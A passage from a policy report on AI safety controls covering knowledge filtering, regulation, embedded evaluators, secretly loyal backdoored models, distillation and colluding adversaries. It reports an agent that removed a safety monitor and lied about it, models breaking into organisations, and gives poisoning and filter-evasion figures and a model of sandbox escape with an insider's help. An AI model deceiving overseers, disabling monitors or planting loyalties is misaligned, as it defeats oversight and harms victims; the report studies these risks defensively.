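This is a much better result than any refusal training has produced, but the attack was small, using about 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips). Running the eight chips from the previous section's retraining example for 3.6 days would provide about 20 times as much compute. The experiment can't show whether the models would withstand an attack of that size.

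### Making the knowledge harder to put back

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to improve on filtering whole documents by removing individual tokens from the training data, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect grew with the amount of training, which is encouraging for larger models.

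In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as their test topic. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such text as a model trained without any filtering.

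| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The ratio rose steeply with model size, and general abilities suffered little. But 2.09 million tokens is about 1.6 million words, roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the larger model. If the same fraction applied to a frontier model, a thief who could afford to run it could probably afford to retrain it. The ratio might keep rising, but Kimi K3 is about 2,700 times larger than the largest model Glarou and Jaggi tested, so the trend may not hold at that scale.

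Glarou and Jaggi's figures look much worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone withstood 300 million tokens. But *Deep Ignorance* tested models on biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. When Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on medical questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the one that was only filtered at the end of a much longer attack.

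### What if the thief supplies the documents?

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if someone includes that fact in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Extra training that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous material prevented this, but none of the defences they tested held when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the documents, as a thief could.

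O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less in such cases, because a person who can find the documents could read them without its help. That is a fair point about experts, but a beginner may need the model to explain the documents.

Leaving knowledge out of a model probably works best when the harm depends on particular facts that few other people need. It seems less promising for cyberattacks, because hackers and good programmers share much of the same knowledge. Removing it all would make the product worse, and the model might still work out some of the missing techniques.

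O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that keeps its weights private could also leave dangerous biology knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model could search only when answering trusted customers. A trusted vaccine researcher would still get her answers, but a thief who took only the weights would have to find the documents himself.

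## What restrains a developer who runs its own controls?

Suppose a developer's model breaks into another company's computers during a test. If the law requires a report and the developer says nothing, it is concealing facts from its regulator. If the developer had only promised to publish such incidents, it may break no law by announcing that it will stop. If it operates where no government requires a report, nobody may be able to demand one.

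Only the developer that conceals the incident is rogue. Openly changing a promise is lawful, although the public may lose just as much protection. To deal with concealment, a regulator needs someone who can uncover what a developer hides. A law can limit open changes by setting a minimum that developers' promises must meet. Neither remedy helps much against a developer the law can't reach.

### The developer holds the evidence

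Alignment training, monitoring and sandboxing produce evidence of how well they work, such as test scores, flagged conversations and network logs. But the developer collects this evidence on its own machines and decides how much to publish. If it runs ten safety tests and publishes only the seven that its model passed, readers can't distinguish it from a developer that ran only seven tests and whose model passed them all.

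Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, at least two of which hadn't noticed. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI said in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. But outsiders can't tell how many similar cases developers haven't disclosed.

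Developers also have good reasons to keep some things private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information would help malicious actors and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive.

A safety case is the written argument that OpenAI's Control Room requires for jobs with agents. It makes the evidence easier to check, but it restrains a developer only if somebody else can reject it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. If a developer argues that its model can't reach the internet, for example, the safety case should include who tested the barrier and what they found. The Hugging Face break-in began with internal use, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers can use safety cases for decisions about internal use too.

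### Who can pause a model?

Carlucci and colleagues tested how much outsiders can learn from the documents that developers already publish. In other industries, engineers write a "concept of operations", which says who controls a system, what they may do and what information they receive. AI developers don't publish one, so the researchers wrote one for a typical developer. They drew on the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as technical reports and laws. They then analysed it in two passes:

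1. They looked at each control that the documents describe and asked who operates it, what information that person receives and how they coordinate with others. Where the documents were silent, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.
2. They compared the requirements from the first pass with other evidence, including whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

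The first pass found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and sandboxing in some detail but say much less about who is in charge. Nobody is named as responsible for:

- pausing or restricting a model;
- reporting incidents;
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter; or
- keeping the rules on access up to date.

The documents also name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it.

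The researchers stress that companies may well have people in all of these roles without saying so. They also built their typical developer from several companies' material, so the study can't show that any one company has a particular gap. Still, the risk assessments and summaries correspond to duties under California law, so outsiders should be able to learn who does this work.

The study also explains how controls can weaken without anybody deciding to weaken them. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that rarely find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while AI agents write more code. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they reduce protection while the published policy stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data, so they haven't confirmed that this happens at any developer.

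To detect it, they propose that developers regularly report figures such as the number and age of exceptions and the time between an alert and a response. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so developers would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### What can the laws compel?

| Outside check | Status in early December 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
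| EU AI Act | The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August | Documents, access to a model for evaluation, restriction or withdrawal of a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar information |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with the audit duty starting in 2028 | Similar information, and later an outside audit |
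| White House accord | Signed in September | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the US House of Representatives | Nothing yet |

The EU has the strongest powers of these. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $150 million. By contrast, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the three state laws cap a developer's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. For the same company, $3 million is 0.06% of yearly revenue.

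A small fine can still matter if it comes with bad publicity. A lawsuit, such as the one California's attorney general has brought against OpenAI, can also force a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private.

The state laws mostly require developers to provide information, most of which developers still write themselves. OpenAI says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it ties to those laws, covers its released models and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, so a regulator relying on the framework might learn little about the safeguards on such a model.

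In the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

### Whistleblowers

All three state laws also protect whistleblowers. An employee may reveal a training run or an incident that a regulator would not otherwise know to request documents about.

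California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence might have to rely on other laws.

Whistleblowing also works better when many people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only ten know, it is about 18%. A large secret training run would probably involve many people, but a few executives could quietly decide to ignore a test result.

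### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

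METR's access is the highest of three levels that Anthropic offers outside evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* sets out how they differ:

| Level | Access | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow review, such as of biological risk | Anthropic must give permission |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator |
| Highest | Close to that of an employee | The evaluator, apart from the limited redactions |

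If a company can block publication, a favourable review is weaker evidence, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one exists. At the highest level, METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide bad news.

Six people can't read everything, however. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell, who welcomes the arrangement but calls it a pilot. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

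OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents, for example, raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions. Six people spending ten minutes on each could read 1,000 alerts in less than a week, but they would need well over a century to read even 10 million sessions. The evaluators therefore rely on the developer's monitors to select what they see. They can partly make up for this by also reading a random sample of sessions, provided that the developer gives them a complete list to sample from.

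The arrangement is also voluntary. Anthropic chose METR, and METR can publish a warning but can't stop a model. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but a developer with something to hide would be the least likely to invite evaluators in. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the law should impose several duties on developers. These include embedded evaluators at every frontier company, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

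### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make some outside checks compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four other members of the House. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size:

- A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model.
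- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

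These powers would be much stronger than the states', but the bill sets a high bar for using them. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would be hard to show that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face came close to that.

The verifier's standard is also loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could approve a very dangerous model.

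The developer would also hire its own verifier, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once hired their auditors. The bill adds government licences, penalties for false reports and a yearly official study of whether verifiers are independent of the industry. The Gujarat experiment suggests that having the government assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund would be better still.

Anthropic's own draft bill would require outside evaluators, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge could protect a developer from a politically motivated order, though the hearing might take too long in an emergency. In his November essay, Amodei went further than the draft and called for regulators who can block a model's training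 and internal use as well as its release.

The bills also differ over state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called a related draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

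Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for frontier safety rules in both parties, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Democrats control Congress and a Republican is president.

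### Who has to be told about an incident?

Infocom, a Greek technology site, lists unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents around OpenAI's September pause in training. One case reportedly involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government only after a delay.

A developer may need time to work out what its agents did, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, so a delay doesn't by itself show that a company concealed anything. But the victim needs the warning while it can still change passwords and check what the agents took, even if the developer hasn't finished investigating.

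The American laws don't deal well with this case. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI might have had to report it to the US Commerce Department and to any state attorneys general who had asked for such reports. The bill's summary lists no duty to warn the victim, whether an Australian agency or an American hospital. A better rule would require the developer to warn the victim as soon as it had good reason to suspect its own model, and to send the regulator a full account later.

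### When a company changes its promise

The first safety policies from AI companies set conditions under which the developer would stop developing or releasing a model, as METR noted in its comparison of them. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

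Anthropic argues, plausibly, that if a careful developer stops while a less careful one carries on, the world may end up with the same dangerous model and weaker safeguards. Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But most developers think they are more careful than their rivals, so nearly all of them could use this reasoning to justify not pausing.

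The change appears to have been lawful. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change the frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification. A developer can therefore weaken its promises as long as it does so openly. The FRONTIER Act would limit how far a developer could weaken them by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework.

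In November, although its old promise no longer applied, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He describes such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

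The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes give something up for safety. But competitors and regulators can't base their plans on an experiment that Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is experimenting with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The shorter wait is understandable, since a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would delay its American rivals too. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

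Some critics want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a judgment Anthropic would make itself.

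### A limit that outsiders can't measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit for their models and not cross it until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. He gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as one example of the progress required. He wants to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

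When a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. The last column below converts OpenAI's published scores into a typical probability, e^(−score), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
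|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that solved open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Infocom points out that outsiders can't verify the scores because they come from OpenAI's private code. The scores may still be correct, but if OpenAI said a new model scored 0.71 against a limit of 0.70, everyone else would have to trust it.

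Comparing developers' models would be harder still, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 170. The first divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 170 ÷ 250 = 0.68. The second divides it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.85. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.70 would stop the first model and allow the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

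Other problems are harder to fix. Pachocki acknowledges that developers train on different data, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without lowering its perplexity. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify what progress would lift the limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

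An independent evaluator could test every developer's models on a secret set of texts. But a limit on capability would give developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to look less capable. A developer might submit a weaker model and keep the stronger one for its own research. To catch this, the evaluator would need to see what else the developer was training, which requires the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

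OpenAI took a risk in publishing the scores, because they reveal its progress to competitors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as saying that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed common limits in a post of their own. Anews reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for rules that apply to everyone. Their post left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

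### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

Every legal check has limits. The EU can keep a model off its market, but it has little power over a company that sells nothing there. The FRONTIER Act's audits would not cover a developer that had spent less than $1 billion, even if it had trained a very capable model cheaply. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so its emergency powers would do little to restrain a government that misused a model itself.

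A foreign developer can ignore American audits unless it needs something from the United States. Amodei therefore wants domestic rules alongside export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, better protection of weights and a crackdown on distillation. These measures can slow a foreign developer, but they don't show a regulator what the developer is building or make the developer monitor its models. That would require the developer's own government to impose similar rules and let someone check that it enforces them.

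## Which threats does none of the four families cover?

The four families cover a threat badly if at least one of them meets all three conditions but often misses the harm. They don't cover it at all if every family fails at least one condition. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because a better filter will catch more misusing customers but won't stop someone who can switch it off.

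### The insider who plants a hidden loyalty

Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly adds examples to a model's training data. The model then behaves normally except when it writes software for one bank, where it leaves a flaw that the engineer's friends can use.

The model now has a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term when somebody has deliberately made a model advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a state, company or executive, without telling its operators, auditors or users. The engineer's model has a narrow loyalty, with one trigger and one action. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the actor in every conversation and choose how to do it.

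Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that narrow triggers are already feasible. They think current models lack the awareness and independence needed for a broad loyalty, but that models may soon have both.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders already have legitimate access, so they don't have to break in first as outside attackers do. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit they can't yet stop sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

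Executives are even harder to restrain. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One precedent they cite is the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which cars passed official tests because their software detected when they were being tested.

### Why do ordinary tests miss it?

A tester is unlikely to hit a narrow trigger by chance. If a loyalty shows up in one conversation in 100,000 (an invented rate), 10,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Once the model has 10 million conversations a day, the loyalty will show up in about 100 of them.

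In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models of three sizes to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. They then tried to detect this loyalty by auditing the models without looking at the weights.

None of the researchers' five questioning methods found the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the conditions that triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, the highest success rate was 17%. Petri, the automated auditing tool, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals unless the auditor knew both the politician and the conditions. The researchers made only 30 attempts with each method on each model, so the exact rates are uncertain. Methods that read a model's internal activity might do better.

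An auditor could try every plausible combination of beneficiary and trigger, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 50 beneficiaries, 200 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would take 200,000 conversations.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each training set. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. A careful insider could poison a much smaller share, or use examples that look innocent.

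### What could stop the insider?

Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence:

- **Infrastructure security** makes secret changes harder. More than one person has to approve a change to the data or the release of a model, and nobody can edit the logs. The developer also compares a checksum (a short code computed from a file) with the approved one, which reveals whether somebody has swapped the weights. This is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing.
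- **Data auditing** filters out suspicious examples and records where the rest came from.
- **Model auditing** tests the finished model's behaviour and examines its internal workings.
- **AI control** assumes that the other defences may have failed, so the developer monitors the model, limits its independence and isolates it.

They consider all four significantly underdeveloped. An attacker could overcome filtering, for example, by adding more poisoned text. They cite an experiment in which 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a trigger. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would need 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about three parts in a million of a 100-trillion-token training set.

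AI control combines two of the four families, monitoring and sandboxing. Both can meet all three conditions against an engineer who has no control over either, and they could limit a secretly loyal model to small, subtle actions. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to training could compromise the monitor too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a trigger in a safety filter. The four families therefore protect poorly against ordinary insiders.

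None of the four families covers an executive who can override every internal control. Chip controls don't help either, because a secretly loyal model does much the same calculations as an honest one. The best remedies lie outside the families. The approval rules should apply to executives, and the monitor should come from a different supplier than the model. Outside evaluators could also check who has access to what, a task described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Customers can protect themselves to some extent by having models from several developers check each other's work, since one insider is unlikely to have compromised them all. There is little evidence yet of how well these precautions work against secret loyalties.

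### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can try to copy a rival model's abilities by becoming a customer, collecting the model's answers, and training a "student" model on them. The expensive model then has to solve each problem only once. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example from 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

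American accusations grew during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

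In a joint warning about distillation on 8 September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development.

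China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

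The best clue may be that American safeguards against distillation slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, and partly held up Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to Reuters' sources. One source says Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. If that is right, Moonshot values the models' answers enough to look for them elsewhere. But the sources are anonymous, and a delay doesn't show how much of the finished model came from distillation.

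Distillation also can't replace a developer's own computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking it mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Limits on computing power would do more to delay the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need. Distillation therefore probably helps these developers considerably, but nobody has published evidence that establishes how much.

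### Can a developer stop its customers from copying?

Monitoring meets the three conditions for distillation, because the copier needs the model's answers, can't alter the developer's servers, and faces a developer that wants to stop him. But he is hard to recognise. A request to fix a program is harmless, so there is nothing to refuse or flag. Anthropic's February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might well produce. Only the pattern across thousands of accounts reveals the copying, so the four families cover distillation badly.

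A distilled copy of a model is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic warned that distilled models would lack safeguards and could help with weapons or cybercrime, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The copy can learn the original model's skills, but the original developer's filters and account reviews don't cover it.

The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so the answers are less useful for training. Sharing would help against a copier who moves from one company to the next, as Moonshot reportedly did. Altering answers could harm honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspects.

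Outside the four families, the main measures against distillation are contracts and sanctions. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale either. OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but contracts have not stopped the practice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, though the effect of sanctions is hard to predict.

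### Weights that the developer gives away

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets what a weight thief would have had to steal. None of the four families covers this threat, because each fails against a single determined user for the same reasons it fails against the thief.

Many companies still think publication is worth the risk. In July 2026 more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks". According to CBS News, they argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and help defenders, who need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks.

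The break-in at Hugging Face supports their point about defence. When the company investigated, the safeguards on Claude and other closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

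The strongest argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but got no reply. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model the same day, people could have kept using the copies they had already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can ban an abusive user's account and improve the filter for everybody.

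For the most dangerous abilities, the benefits to defenders probably don't outweigh a mistake the developer can't correct. A company such as Hugging Face could get much of the same help from a closed model if the developer vetted the company and approved its access before the emergency.

The most important measure is therefore the decision whether to publish a model. Before deciding, a developer can remove the model's refusals, as an attacker would, and test what it does without them. The evidence for this kind of testing is fairly strong, because researchers have repeatedly shown that refusals are easy to remove. But the test doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable, and a developer abroad can ignore it.

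Governments could also discourage the use of particular models. Dean Ball, a commentator quoted in Transformer, predicts that the Trump administration will create legal risk around Chinese open-weight models. Their developers might lose some business, but criminals could still download the models.

### A state that holds every role

None of the four families covers a government that trains a model to track its critics, if the chips come from a state-owned factory and the inspectors report to the minister in charge of the project. Chip controls work against a rogue developer because the developer, the regulator and the chip supplier are separate, but here the government controls all three. All four families fail the third condition, because the government chooses what the model learns, receives the monitors' alerts, sets the sandbox's permissions and decides whether the chips have meters.

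Other countries have some influence over such a government while it needs imported chips. China is not in that position yet, since its leading developers are companies and some still depend heavily on American chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, export controls will become somewhat less effective.

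Within a country, independent courts, a legislature and a free press can restrain the government, but a government that wants to track its critics may already have weakened them. Between countries, the obvious measure is a treaty that lets each side inspect the other's data centres. Nuclear inspections are a long-standing precedent, but AI inspections on this scale are untested and would probably miss retraining on a few chips.

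Such a treaty doesn't look close. The National Law Review reports that after the September accusations, China's Commerce Ministry said it was willing to hold government-to-government talks about AI but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

### When adversaries work together

A control that stops two adversaries separately may still fail when they cooperate, because each can supply what the other lacks. For example, a misaligned model in a sandbox can't change its own permissions, but an engineer can change them for it.

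| Combination | Family | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model and insider | Sandboxing | Nobody who controls the settings will help the model |
| Misaligned model and insider | Runtime monitoring | Whoever receives an alert will act on it |
| Misaligned model and the successor it helps to train | Training-time alignment | The developer decides what the next model learns |
| Distilling customer and a developer who publishes weights | Runtime monitoring | The ability stays on the original developer's servers |
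| Weight thief and misaligned model | Sandboxing | Whoever runs the model wants to contain it |
| Rogue developer and a friendly government | Hardware-enabled compute governance | The regulator is independent of the developer |

The insider doesn't have to start out with bad intentions. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that persuades a senior security engineer to help it escape. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats the model itself as a kind of insider, since it can also misuse access the company has given it.

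An accomplice can greatly increase the risk of an undetected escape, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting out of its sandbox, and the monitors miss 10% of escapes. The chance of an undetected escape is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. If one engineer controls both the sandbox and the monitors, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that he helps the model escape undetected, the risk rises to about 0.6%. A sandbox ten times as strong would reduce it only to about 0.51%, because the engineer could still let the model out.

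Giving the two controls to different engineers works better because, as with two-person approval, one dishonest engineer leaves the other control in place. If each engineer has an independent 1 in 200 chance of helping, the total risk is only about 0.16%. Dividing control this way is common in computer security, but it is untested against a model that could influence both engineers at once.

A model that helps train its successor would not need a human accomplice to tamper with the training. Banerjee and Aarne warn that it might do so to pass on its own aims, though they doubt that current models can. The approval rules and data records they propose against human insiders would also apply here, as long as a person gives the approval.

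Distillation followed by publication may be the most practical combination today. Even if a developer keeps its weights perfectly secure, some of the model's abilities can end up in a file that anyone can download. This requires no break-in, and the original developer can't ban the people who download the copy.

### Harm that nobody intends

Suppose two hospitals use AI agents to buy a scarce drug, and each agent has instructions to offer 10% more than the other's last bid. After 20 bids, the price is about 6.7 times what it was (1.1²⁰). A third hospital can't afford the drug, so its patients go without it.

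Neither agent is misaligned, because both did what their hospitals asked. No customer wanted to cause harm, and nobody hid anything from a regulator. A monitor would see a series of reasonable bids, and the sandbox would allow them because bidding is the agents' job. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such risks structural.

Matching controls to adversaries can't find this harm, because the method depends on identifying who might cause it and tracing their route, and here there is no adversary. The three conditions don't apply either, since they concern what an adversary can avoid or alter. Even a thorough check of each agent on its own would miss the problem, which arises only when the agents bid against each other.

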